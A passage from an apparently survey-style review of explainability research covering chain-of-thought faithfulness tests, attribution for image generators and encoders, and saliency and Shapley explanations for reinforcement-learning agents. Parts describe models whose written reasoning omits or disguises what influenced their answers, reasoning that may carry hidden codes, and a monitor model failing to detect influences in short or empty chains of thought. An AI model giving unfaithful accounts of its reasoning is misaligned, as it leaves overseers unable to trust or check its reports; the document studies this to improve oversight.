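| Task | Original answers correct | Correct answers that the verifier reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 93.2% | 98.1% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 75.6% | 95.4% |
| Reasoning about code (CRUXEval) | 44.9% | 94.9% |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 70.0% | 85.8% |
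| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 24.0% | 38.5% |

The prompt can affect how complete an explanation is as much as the task does. On BBH, the verifier reproduced 95.8% of the correct answers when the model used an ordinary chain of thought, but 45.7% when it planned before solving. Accuracy was similar with both prompts, so a correct answer did not guarantee a complete explanation.

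Yang's test shows only that the steps are enough to reach the answer, although Yang describes it as a check on faithfulness. A model could recall the answer to a familiar problem, write a textbook derivation and pass. An explanation that accurately reported the mistaken step behind a wrong answer would normally fail, because the verifier has to reach the correct answer. The low score on HotpotQA need not mean that the explanations were unfaithful, since the answers depend on outside facts that the steps may not contain.

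TRUE has two further parts. One varies the details of a question and combines the resulting steps into a graph of the routes a model might take. On mathematics, a language model predicting whether reasoning would succeed had an average error (cross-entropy) of 0.85 with the graph and 4.63 without it. But always predicting 50% would give an error of 0.69, assuming natural logarithms, so the graph mainly prevented very overconfident predictions. The other part finds recurring mistakes in groups of similar questions and uses Shapley values to estimate how much each contributes to wrong answers. For a group of algebra problems, misapplying formulas contributed most. When Yang repeated the analysis on smaller samples, the lists of mistakes were fairly stable, but the order of the mistakes often changed.

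### Can an explanation omit a cause and still be faithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that planted-cue tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A short text can't list everything that influenced an answer, and the steps it does contain may have mattered. Only some tests address this argument.

| Test | What a good result shows | Evidence that the stated steps affected the answer? |
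|---|---|---|
| Planted cue | The explanation mentions a known influence | No |
| Concept comparison | The explanation mentions the strongest influences | No |
| Predicting related answers | The explanation contains useful information | No |
| TRUE's verifier | The steps are enough to reach the answer | No |
| Editing or removing the reasoning | The answer depends on the text | Yes |
| Answering without reasoning | The model needs to write something | Only that writing helped |

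In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues introduced tests that cut chains of thought short, added mistakes to them or paraphrased them. If the answer stayed the same, they took the reasoning to be an afterthought. By this measure, faithfulness rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questioned that trend, and its title suggests a simpler explanation, that larger models more often get the answer right without reasoning.

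Zaman and Srivastava took chains of thought that had failed a test because they didn't mention a hint planted in the prompt, and replaced each chain with three dots. In many of their experiments on small models, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and the rate reached as high as 60%. In those cases, the chain had affected the answer even though it omitted the hint. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret because the hint was still in the prompt. If the hint and the reasoning were each enough to produce the answer, removing only the reasoning would not change it.

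Their next test separates the two influences. Let $p(x,c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given prompt $x$ and chain of thought $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the prompt with the hint and the chain of thought it produces. Then

$$\text{direct effect}=p(x_h,c)-p(x,c),\qquad \text{indirect effect}=p(x,c_h)-p(x,c),$$

averaged over the questions. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.1 with neither the hint nor its reasoning, 0.3 with the hint and the original reasoning, and 0.5 with the new reasoning and no hint. The direct effect is 0.2 and the indirect effect, which works through the chain of thought, is 0.4. With a professor's opinion as the hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three datasets. When the hint was an answer in the metadata, the direct effect was usually larger, which is what one would expect if the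 reasoning came after the decision.

This is good evidence that the written steps affected the model's answer. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to detect a bias, because the hint influenced the answer through the chain of thought without being identified there as the source.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains of thought per question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned the hint reached about 90% for one model, and they take this as a sign that single chains are incomplete. But a model that disclosed the hint in only 13% of its chains would also reach about 90% over 16 independent chains, and most users read only one explanation. Only 36% of the disclosures reported by the judging model were real, and sampling more chains gives it more chances to report a false one. The editing results are more reliable because they held when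 the researchers kept only chains that contained none of the hint's words.

### When a task requires written reasoning

Another reply to the planted-cue results is that the questions were too easy. A model that can answer a multiple-choice question at once doesn't need its chain of thought, but one that must work through a long problem in writing has to write down some of that work. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) links faithfulness to how much a model depends on its chain of thought, and reports that chains of thought are more faithful in low-resource languages.

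To test this reply, researchers compare a model's performance with and without written reasoning. A large difference shows that the model needs the writing, but the words might still only give it room for computation, or carry information in a code. Researchers therefore also have to edit and paraphrase the text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns against relying on any one test, since training that improves a model's score on one measure of faithfulness may not improve it on another.

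OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model can do far more without written reasoning (a chain of thought) than earlier models could. In one demonstration, the model was told not to reason about a trivia question. It filled its chain of thought with a description of sunlight crossing a desk and still answered correctly.

OpenAI also had a second model read Astra's chains of thought and judge, among other things, whether a planted change had influenced the answer. These judgements were generally more accurate for longer chains. They were less accurate for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra's chains were shorter and more often empty. The difference between the models mostly disappeared for longer chains, which supports the idea that reasoning is more informative when a model does more of it in writing.

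"Patient Opinion", a test on health questions, was an exception. The planted change shifted Astra's answers, but even long chains of thought gave a rationale that appeared independent of it. Astra's final answers mentioned the change more often than its predecessor's did. Someone who reads only the chain of thought can therefore miss an influence that the final answer discloses. Young's study found the opposite pattern.

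Davies and Bearman reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. Anthropic publishes scores for unfaithful reasoning from an automated audit. The scores are improving in its more powerful models, but unfaithful reasoning persists. Google DeepMind does not systematically report faithfulness tests in its safety reports. None of the three publishes a set of tests that covers afterthoughts, idle text and hidden codes. Outsiders need the raw chain of thought to repeat the tests, but developers often have reasons to withhold it, such as preventing competitors from training on it.

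## What can be explained in models that generate images or learn without labels?

Image generators don't produce a single score for each label, which is what made image classifiers convenient to explain. They usually take a written prompt and output a picture. A colour picture of 512 × 512 pixels has 786,432 values, and none of them is the obvious one to explain. Encoders, which turn an input into a list of numbers for other software to use, pose a similar problem because the individual numbers usually have no known meaning.

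People ask three questions about text-to-image models: which words in the prompt shaped which part of the picture, which training images influenced it, and which directions in the model's internal activations control a property such as artistic style. Changing the prompt helps answer only the first. The second depends on what the model would have produced if it had been trained on different images, and the third requires white-box access.

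Most of this research concerns diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the prompt. A number called the seed determines the starting noise. In *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025), changing the seed altered pictures more than changing a word that specified their style, so an investigator who doesn't fix the seed may mistake random variation for the effect of a word. If a service doesn't let users fix the seed, the investigator has to compare several pictures per prompt. Models differ in how much their pictures vary. *Words Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) estimated that users can try 10 to 20 seeds per prompt with Imagen, and 100 to 200 with DALL-E 3, before new pictures become too similar to earlier ones.

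### Removing words from an instruction

*Mapping the Mind of an Instruction-based Image Editing using SMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2024) applied SMILE, which uses LIME-style regression, to models that edit images according to written instructions. SMILE is the forerunner of gSMILE, the method for generated text.

1. Edit a picture with the full instruction, such as "Transform the weather to make it snowing", and keep the result as a reference.
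2. Delete words in various combinations and edit the same original picture with each shortened instruction. The seed should also stay the same, so that only the words differ.
3. Use DINOv2, a network that learned to represent pictures without labels, to convert each result into a list of numbers, and measure its distance from the reference.
4. As in LIME, fit a weighted linear model, here one that predicts the distances from the words kept. Instructions closer in meaning to the full one count for more.

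If the snow disappears whenever "snowing" does, the word gets a strongly negative coefficient, because keeping it reduces the distance.

A coefficient measures how much the picture changed, but not where or how. Two words could have equal coefficients even if one added snow to the roofs and the other changed the colour of a coat. SMILE therefore identifies influential words but does not link them to regions of the picture.

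Dehghani and colleagues tested SMILE by marking the keywords in each instruction and checking whether it ranked them above the other words. They used ten instructions on one picture, then one instruction on ten pictures. The table gives the ROC-AUC for these tests (0.5 is chance) and the share of the variation in distance that the linear model explained for the snow instruction.

| Editor | Ten instructions | Ten pictures | Variation explained |
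|---|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.89 | 1.00 | 72% |
| Img2Img-Turbo | 0.84 | 1.00 | 62% |
| Diffusers-Inpaint | 0.44 | 0.40 | 13% |

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because SMILE only had to find the same keywords ten times. The low scores are hard to interpret. Dehghani and colleagues attribute the poor fit for Diffusers-Inpaint to the editor's poor performance. If an editor ignores its instruction, a faithful explanation should give "snowing" little weight, but this test would count that as a mistake. Dehghani's later thesis, *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026), suggests instead that some editors may need other ways of altering the text. The test can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers chose the keywords by their meaning and did not measure their effects.

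The linear model, which adds up the separate effects of each word, also fitted less well with more data. For InstructPix2Pix, the variation it explained fell from 78% with 32 shortened instructions to 51% with 256. The larger sample must have included repeats, because the seven words of the snow instruction allow only 128 combinations. Explaining one edit with 60 shortened instructions took about 20 minutes, and LIME took 17 minutes, so most of the time went on generating pictures.

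### Changing one concept at a time

Deleting words can leave an instruction that nobody would give an editor, such as "Transform the to it". In *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead add, remove or replace one concept and rewrite the rest of the prompt to fit. For example, if they replace the man in "a man and his son" with a woman, they also change "his" to "her".

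They aim for a global explanation. Gemini judges whether each new picture matches its prompt, and a language model condenses the results into rules about which edits cause mismatches. The researchers tested the rules by having a language model use them to predict Gemini's verdicts on new edits. For Imagen 4, accuracy rose from 82% with the first draft of the rules to 92% with the final version. Results for DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image 1 were similar. According to the rules, Imagen 4 tended to fail when a prompt contained conflicting details about the setting, while GPT-Image 1 tended to fail when an edit removed the object of a verb.

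This tests simulatability with a model in place of a person, and it is better evidence than matching hand-picked keywords. But a rule might describe pictures that confuse the judge rather than pictures the generator got wrong, and Kalibhat and colleagues say more research is needed to separate the two. They also generated three pictures per prompt and counted only the worst, so the rules describe occasional failures as well as typical ones.

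### DAAM and cross-attention

In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) wanted a heat map for each word of a prompt. They decided against perturbation because even minor changes produced very different pictures in their pilot experiments. An image-editing model's input picture probably helps keep the layout stable, but a model that starts from noise has no input picture. Gradients would have required a backward pass for every pixel at every step.

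DAAM is a white-box method that uses cross-attention, the part of Stable Diffusion that connects words to locations in the picture. At each step, every location gives each word a weight between 0 and 1. The network repeats this calculation in several layers and, within each layer, in several parallel "heads". DAAM enlarges all the resulting grids to the size of the picture and adds them up:

$$D_k(p)=\sum_{t}\sum_{l}\sum_{h}A_{t,l,h}(p,k).$$

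Here $A_{t,l,h}(p,k)$ is the weight that location $p$ gives to word $k$ at step $t$, in layer $l$ and head $h$. One run of the model produces the maps for every word.

In their first test, Tang and colleagues generated 200 pictures, half from ordinary captions and half from captions with the nouns swapped to create odd scenes. They outlined the named objects by hand and compared the outlines with DAAM's maps. For common objects in the ordinary scenes, the overlap (shared area divided by total area) was 65%. Marking the whole picture scored 20%, and systems trained on outlined objects scored 79% to 84%. DAAM scored 61% on the odd scenes.

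In the second test, crowd workers rated maps for words of all kinds. After the researchers excluded words too abstract to judge, such as "the", average ratings for the remaining parts of speech ranged from 3.4 to 4.2 out of 5. Tang and colleagues present these ratings as evidence that the maps are plausible.

Neither test shows that a word caused what appears in its region. A technique used in *BiasMap* (2025) can draw an attention map for a concept that was never in the prompt. The map may locate the concept in the picture, but a word that wasn't in the prompt can't have influenced the image. Maps can also miss real influence. *TRCE* (2025) reports that much of a prompt's meaning ends up in the markers that follow its last word. When researchers blanked the attention maps of those markers but left the words' own maps intact, a prompt for a person without clothes produced a clothed person.

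The best evidence that DAAM reflects a word's influence on the image comes from changing the prompt. For a prompt about a rusty shovel in a clean shed, the map for "rusty" spread far beyond the shovel. When Tang and colleagues replaced "rusty" with "wooden" and held the layout fixed, the shed turned wooden too. DAAM can also help diagnose failures. Stable Diffusion often draws only one animal when asked for a giraffe and a zebra. Across 1,000 prompts for two objects, both appeared in 72% to 78% of pictures when their maps overlapped little, but in only 10% to 36% when they overlapped heavily.

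Later researchers have mostly extended or refined these maps. *ELBO-T2IAlign* (2025) extracts them from newer models that process text and image together, and *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) identifies the heads that respond most to a given concept. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) uses maps from the first few steps to predict the quality of the finished picture. Maps for words that don't name objects remain hard to interpret, as *D-Fusion* (2025) notes. A sharper map still doesn't establish cause, so an investigator also has to change the word and check how the image changes. Dehghani and colleagues propose linking SMILE to attention maps as future work.

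### Influence from training images

A training image's influence is the difference that leaving it out would have made. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, write this as

$$\delta^{n}L(x)=L(x,\theta_{-n})-L(x,\theta),$$

where $L$ is the model's error on an example $x$, $\theta$ is the set of trained weights, and $\theta_{-n}$ is what the weights would have been without training image $n$. A positive value means that the image helped.

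Directly measuring the influence of training data for one image requires retraining the model, and Stable Diffusion 2.0 was trained on 5 billion captioned images. Researchers therefore estimate influence from gradients or by "unlearning", which adjusts a trained model to forget chosen images. Even these estimates take a lot of computation for each picture. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, trained a fast search system to imitate a slow unlearning method. The system finds influential training images in a few seconds, at least 2,500 times faster than existing methods. They tested it on medium-sized models and on Stable Diffusion.

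The faster search makes it practical to look for the training images that influenced a large model's output, but it doesn't make the results easier to verify. With a medium-sized model, someone can delete the top-ranked images, retrain, and see whether the model still produces the picture. With a model as large as Stable Diffusion, each check would require a full training run. Agreement with the slow method can't replace this check, because the faster search learns from the slow method's estimates and will copy their errors.

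Retraining can also mislead. Removing one of several near-copies of a photograph from the training data may not change the generated picture, even if the copies together determined it. Two training runs also differ by chance, which could hide the effect of one image among billions.

Some researchers test their methods in cases where they already know the answer. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on small collections, including one with known sources for each picture's subject, style and background. For a watercolour of the Pokémon character Eevee in a bamboo forest, the method could search separately for the sources of the character, the watercolour style and the forest. Success on a small collection is encouraging but doesn't show that the method would be accurate on billions of images.

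Outsiders can use *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025), which compares patches of the generated picture with patches of training images, without using the model. The result would be the same for any model that had produced that picture from the same collection, so it shows resemblance more than influence. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) instead divides credit for a model's overall properties among the people or organisations that supplied the data. This credit should be easier to check, since removing all of one contributor's data usually has a larger effect than removing one image. Work on tracing individual pictures continued into autumn 2026, with *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) and *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026).

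### Directions inside an image generator

Researchers find out where a model stores a property by changing its internal activations and seeing how the picture changes. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) describes such experiments on artistic styles and copyrighted objects. Information about them was spread across many layers of the network that removes the noise, but concentrated in particular places in the text encoder, which processes the prompt. Later work found specific cross-attention layers that store styles and general facts.

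Finding the right layer narrows the search but does not reveal the circuit, the full series of computations that produces a style. Lin and colleagues say that extracting circuits is an open problem for models that combine images and text, and they consider these models much less well understood than language models.

### Attribution without a label

An encoder's output is a vector, a list of numbers such as (3, 1), so ordinary attribution has no single score to explain. Crabbé and van der Schaar create one by comparing the vector for an altered input $\tilde{x}$ with the vector for the original input $x$:

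$$g_x(\tilde{x})=\sum_{j}f_j(x)\,f_j(\tilde{x}),\qquad b_i=a_i(g_x,x).$$

Here $f_j$ is the $j$th number in the encoder's output, $a_i$ is an existing attribution method, and $b_i$ is the resulting score for part $i$ of the input. The attribution method must be linear, meaning the score for a sum of functions is the sum of their scores. SHAP is linear and needs only the encoder's output vectors, so it works without access to the encoder's internals.

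Suppose the original vector is (3, 1). Compared with itself, it scores 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. If hiding one part of the input changes the vector to (1, 1), the score falls to 4, so leave-one-out gives that part an importance of 6. If hiding another part gives (3, 0), the score falls to 9, and that part gets an importance of 1. But the comparison can miss some changes. A vector of (2, 4) also scores 10, even though it is as far from the original vector as the original is from zero.

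Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the approach on encoders for handwritten digits, heartbeats and small photographs. When they masked the highest-scoring pixels or time steps, the vector moved much further than when they masked random ones. The test did not simply repeat the calculation, because distance registers changes that the comparison score can miss. Integrated Gradients, which needs white-box access, did best on all three encoders.

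Combining all the numbers in a vector could hide useful detail if each had its own meaning. The researchers therefore examined encoders designed so that each number represents a separate property, such as a shape's position or size. Heat maps for the individual numbers were still hard to interpret. On pictures of simple shapes, training the encoders to separate properties more strongly tended to make the maps more alike, perhaps because position and size can both be read from a shape's edges. Heat maps are therefore a poor way to find out which property a number in the vector represents.

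They also compared four encoders for handwritten digits. One had learned to reproduce images, one to remove noise, one to fill in missing parts and one to classify digits using labels. The classifier's heat maps correlated with those of the other three at 0.32 to 0.44, while the other three correlated with one another at 0.31 to 0.39. Switching from a task without labels to one with labels therefore changed the important pixels about as much as switching between two tasks without labels.

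## Can input scores explain a reinforcement-learning agent's choice of action?

Unlike an encoder, a reinforcement-learning agent usually produces numbers with a clear meaning, but it produces several that mean different things. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, such as the current screen of a video game, chooses an action and may receive a reward, such as points. Training adjusts the agent's policy for choosing actions to increase its return, which is the sum of its future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Many agents also estimate the return. A state value $V(s)$ is the estimated return from state $s$, and an action value $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated return if the agent takes action $a$ in that state and then follows its policy.

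A set of input scores could explain the probability of an action, the estimated return, or the return the agent actually collects. Comparatively few papers explain agents, and the early ones mostly adapted heat maps from image classification.

### Blurring parts of the screen

Researchers first used gradient saliency on agents that play Atari video games, but the maps were hard to interpret. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, used a form of occlusion instead. A grey square would add edges and colours to the screen, so they blurred a small region. Let $I$ be the current frame, $B$ a blurred copy of it, and $M_p$ a mask that is strongest at location $p$ and fades with distance. The altered frame and the two saliency scores are

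$$I'_p=(1-M_p)\odot I+M_p\odot B,\qquad S_\pi(p)=\tfrac12\lVert u(I)-u(I'_p)\rVert^2,\qquad S_V(p)=\tfrac12\bigl(V(I)-V(I'_p)\bigr)^2 .$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $u$ is the list of raw scores that the network converts into action probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues scored every fifth pixel in each direction, so an 80 × 80 frame requires 256 altered copies. The method needs no gradients, but it needs the raw scores and the value estimate, so someone who can see only the agent's moves can't use it.

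The best evidence for the method comes from a test on agents with a deliberately planted flaw. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to copy an expert player and added pixels at the top of the screen that gave away the expert's most likely action. Control agents saw random pixels instead. Both types scored at least as well as people, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play, but could clearly distinguish them using saliency maps. In a survey, 31 students watched one agent of each type play Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. After watching plain videos, 11 students correctly judged the control agent to be more robust, and after watching videos with saliency maps, 18 did. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so a second viewing may account for some of the improvement.

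The maps are harder to interpret when nobody has planted the answer. One agent played Pong and beat the game's built-in opponent over 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting the opponent's predictable movements with a precise series of actions. But their method blurs only the current frame, and this agent remembered earlier ones, so the ball would also have scored low if the agent was tracking it from memory. TimeSHAP avoids this problem for bank transactions by altering the whole transaction history.

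### A change in value that leaves the choice alone

Suppose an agent values "left" at 5 and "right" at 3, so it goes left. Hiding an object lowers the values to 4 and 2. The object affects the expected reward, so a map of the value estimate will highlight it. But the agent still prefers "left" by the same margin, so the object does not explain the choice.

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed a method called SARFA to exclude such objects. It first converts the action values into relative preferences and measures how far the preference for the chosen action $\hat a$ falls when the state changes from $s$ to the altered state $s'$:

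$$P(s,\hat a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}},\qquad \Delta p=P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a).$$

This is the specificity term. In the example, the preference for "left" is 0.88 both before and after, so $\Delta p$ is zero.

The relevance term $K$ concerns the other actions. Let $R_s$ be the relative preferences among all actions except $\hat a$. Then

$$K=\frac{1}{1+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(R_{s'}\,\|\,R_s)},\qquad \text{score}=\frac{2K\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}.$$

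$K$ equals 1 when the other actions keep their relative preferences and falls as those preferences change. The score is the harmonic mean of the two terms, which is low if either term is low. With two actions, the chosen action has only one alternative, so $K$ is always 1. The table therefore adds a third action, "wait", which is also worth 3.

| Hidden object | Left | Right | Wait | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | Score |
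|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 3 | | | |
| A bonus that every action collects | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Treasure on the left | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.84 |
| A wall on the right | 5 | 7 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The wall example shows a weakness of the relevance term. Without the wall the agent would go right, so the wall is a good reason for going left. But SARFA reduces the wall's score from 0.80 to 0.65 because hiding it changes the value of an action the agent did not take. In one of Puri and colleagues' chess positions, removing a black pawn makes an alternative move more attractive, and they consider the pawn irrelevant to the move played. The pawn may be irrelevant to how that move works, but it helps explain why the program chose it over the alternative.

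### Do the chess maps help players?

Puri and colleagues ran their chess experiments on Stockfish, a program that searches ahead through possible moves and was not trained by reinforcement learning. They removed one piece at a time and recorded how Stockfish's action values changed. In 100 puzzles with a single correct move, three expert players marked the important pieces. SARFA's scores matched the majority's choices with an ROC-AUC of 0.92 (0.5 is chance). As with the annotated words in tests on text, this agreement shows that the maps are plausible.

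They also gave 15 puzzles to 40 experienced players, who saw each puzzle with either no map or a map from one of three methods. One method was by Greydanus and colleagues. Another, by Rahul Iyer and colleagues, uses the change in the chosen action's value.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 78 seconds |
| SARFA | 72% | 67 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 41% | 71 seconds |
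| Iyer and colleagues | 25% | 102 seconds |

In Puri and colleagues' own figures, players did worse with either of the older maps than with no map, although they write that the maps from Iyer's method were marginally better than nothing.

SARFA's improvement of 16 percentage points is substantial, but it is stronger evidence that the maps are useful than that they are faithful. If Stockfish found the correct move, a map of the pieces involved in that move hinted at the solution. Any method that highlighted those pieces would have helped, whether or not it reflected how Stockfish chose the move.

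Because SARFA removes pieces one at a time, it can also miss two pieces when either alone would justify the move. Nor can it score an empty square, though an open line of squares is often the reason for a chess move. Puri and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

### Testing claims by changing the game

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined what researchers had concluded from saliency maps of agents. They started with 90 papers and found 46 claims in 11 of them. All 46 took the highlighted areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and 40 went on to explain the agent's behaviour. Only three came with any further experiment. Some could not have been tested as stated, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

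Atrey and colleagues propose a standard form for such claims: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned to represent something specific and therefore behaves in a specific way. Researchers can use a claim in this form to predict what should happen when the game changes. Atrey and colleagues made these changes in Toybox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers set the score or move objects. The game then draws the screen in the usual way, whereas blurring produces a picture that the game would never display. For each test they made separate saliency maps by computing gradients, by blurring, and by hiding whole objects.

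Atrey and colleagues first tested a well-known claim that agents playing Breakout learn to recognise tunnels and aim at them. Good agents often knock a tunnel through the wall of bricks, so that the ball bounces around above it and scores quickly. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which seems to support the claim. If the claim is right, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. Instead, it weakened when they shifted the bricks to the left and strengthened when they shifted them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern. The highlighting therefore depended on the tunnel's location as well as its presence.

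The second claim concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own character, which suggested that the agent was using the score to keep track of its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. Each change affected how much reward the agent collected over 1,000 steps, usually because the agent died early. But the highlighting stayed much the same. Changes in highlighting had correlations of only 0.04 to 0.27 with changes in reward, all but one statistically insignificant.

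The third claim was that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies in order to avoid them, because enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, distance and salience were only weakly related. One enemy tended to be more salient when it was closer, with a correlation of −0.28. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, the correlations for all five were close to zero, between −0.06 and 0.04.

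Despite these results, the map in the second test correctly identified something the agent depended on, since altering the score changed the agent's results. The map could not show how the agent used the score, or which changes to it would do the most harm. The Breakout test measured only the highlighting, not where the agent aimed after the bricks moved, so the agent may still have learned to aim at tunnels in one part of the wall.

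Three claims about two games are too few to show how often saliency maps mislead, but they support Atrey and colleagues' recommendation to use the maps to form hypotheses and then test those hypotheses by experiment.

### Shapley values for an action, a result and a prediction

Anyone who applies Shapley values to an agent must first choose the number to divide. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, argued that earlier researchers had applied SHAP to agents without working out what the results meant. Their successor paper, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025), defines three separate targets. If $C$ is the set of known features of state $s$, they are

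$$v_{\text{action}}(C)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(a\mid S)\mid S_C=s_C\bigr],\quad v_{\text{prediction}}(C)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat V(S)\mid S_C=s_C\bigr],\quad v_{\text{outcome}}(C)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_C}\bigl[G\mid s\bigr].$$

The first averages the probability of action $a$, and the second averages the estimated return, both over the states the agent visits that share the known features. The third is the return $G$ the agent would actually collect if it had to act in state $s$ on the known features alone. The agent then follows the policy $\mu_C$, which uses the averaged action probabilities in $s$ and the original policy everywhere else.

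An example from the paper shows how the three differ. A self-driving car passes two junctions and follows the sign at each. The signs give a direction and a distance, "right, 10 miles" at the first junction and "left, 2 miles" at the second. The car loses 1 point per turn and gains 10 on arrival, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Both turns at the first junction lead to equally long routes, but turning right at the second takes the car off the map. The table gives the Shapley value of the direction. The distance has the same Shapley value as the direction in every case, because either feature is enough to tell the two junctions apart.

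| What the Shapley value explains | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn taken | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Return collected | 0 | +2.5 |
| Predicted return | −0.25 | +0.25 |

Without the sign, the car could be at either junction and has a 50% chance of choosing the turn it actually took. The sign raises this to 100%, and the two features share the gain. At the first junction, the return is 8 whichever way the car turns, so the sign contributes nothing to it. At the second, a car that guesses is equally likely to get 9 or −1, an average of 4. The sign raises this to 9, and each feature gets half of the 5-point gain. The predicted return without a sign is 8.5, the average of 8 and 9. The first sign lowers this prediction because it shows that the destination is still far away.

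Explaining the value estimate can therefore be misleading about why an agent acted. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, a perfect player always draws, so the predicted return is zero in every position. Every square then gets a Shapley value of zero for the prediction, even when the opponent has two in a row and the player has to block. But the Shapley values for the return the agent collects are highest for the opponent's two squares.

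These are conditional Shapley values, so they are the same whether or not the car uses the distance, as with correlated columns in a table. Beechey and colleagues prefer them because the marginal version could pair the first sign's direction with the second sign's distance, a state that never occurs.

### Missing information now or for the whole episode

In the outcome calculation, the features are missing only when the agent is in the state under examination. The 2023 paper also defines a version in which they are missing in every state. The difference is large at the first junction, where the return is still 8 if only the first sign is missing. If both signs are missing and the car happens to turn right, it has to guess at the second junction, and its expected return is −1 + 4 = 3.

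The first version suits a question about a single decision, such as whether the sign affected the result of this turn, and the second suits a question about the whole journey, such as whether a road authority should spend money on signs. Using the first version at the first junction to decide whether to spend that money would make the signs seem worthless.

Averaging the explanations of single decisions doesn't solve this problem. Beechey and colleagues proved that a feature's Shapley values for the probability of any action average to zero over the states an agent visits. The direction's value for turning right is +0.25 at the first junction and −0.25 at the second.

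Information can also reduce an agent's return. In a small grid, the best move was north from every square except one, where it was east. An agent that knew nothing about its position went north six times out of seven, which gave an expected return of 6.83 from one of the squares where north was best. When the agent knew only its vertical position, it could be in either that square or the one where east was best, so it went north two times out of three and its expected return fell to 6.5.

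Such results call for caution because they are easy to explain after the fact. The 2023 paper gave a detailed reason why a simulated taxi's vertical position mattered more than its horizontal position when picking up passengers. The successor paper reports that Beechey and colleagues had accidentally swapped the two values. Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values do not reveal causes or an agent's internal reasoning, and that any interpretation based on them needs its own test.

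### Larger problems

Exact calculation soon becomes impractical because it requires an average over all the states for every possible set of features. The largest exact example in the 2025 framework was a 4 × 4 game of Minesweeper, with 16 features and about 175,000 states. The outcome calculation also requires the environment, or a good simulation of it, to see what happens when the agent acts with less information.

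Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train one network to estimate what the agent would do with features missing and another to predict the Shapley values. To explain the return the agent collects, they add a network that estimates the results of acting with less information. In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with eight features and 53 states, the average squared error was below 0.01. Errors in the earlier networks made the final Shapley values less accurate.

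Beechey and Şimşek also trained the networks on a version with 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training was stable and took about as many updates as it did with 24 and 30 features. But nobody can calculate the true values for a problem of that size, and a low training error shows only that the second network matches the first. In one position, the values were highest for the recent guesses that identified the code and close to zero for unused rows, which is plausible. They say that user studies are still essential.

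### Comparing the methods

Researchers have no agreed test of which of these methods works best. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that studies tend to compare methods in different ways. It describes a benchmark for feature scores that measures fidelity, stability and computing time, and a second test in which an agent sees only the parts of a board that an explanation method selects. Like the automated tests of explanations for text, the second test can show that the selected parts contain usable information, but not that the original agent used it.

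For studies with people, *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends measuring how well participants perform a task, as well as asking for their opinions, and including a condition with no explanation. In the chess experiment, players solved fewer puzzles with the two older methods than with no map. Without a no-map group for comparison, those methods would have looked merely less helpful than SARFA.

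## Can explanations show what an agent does over many steps?

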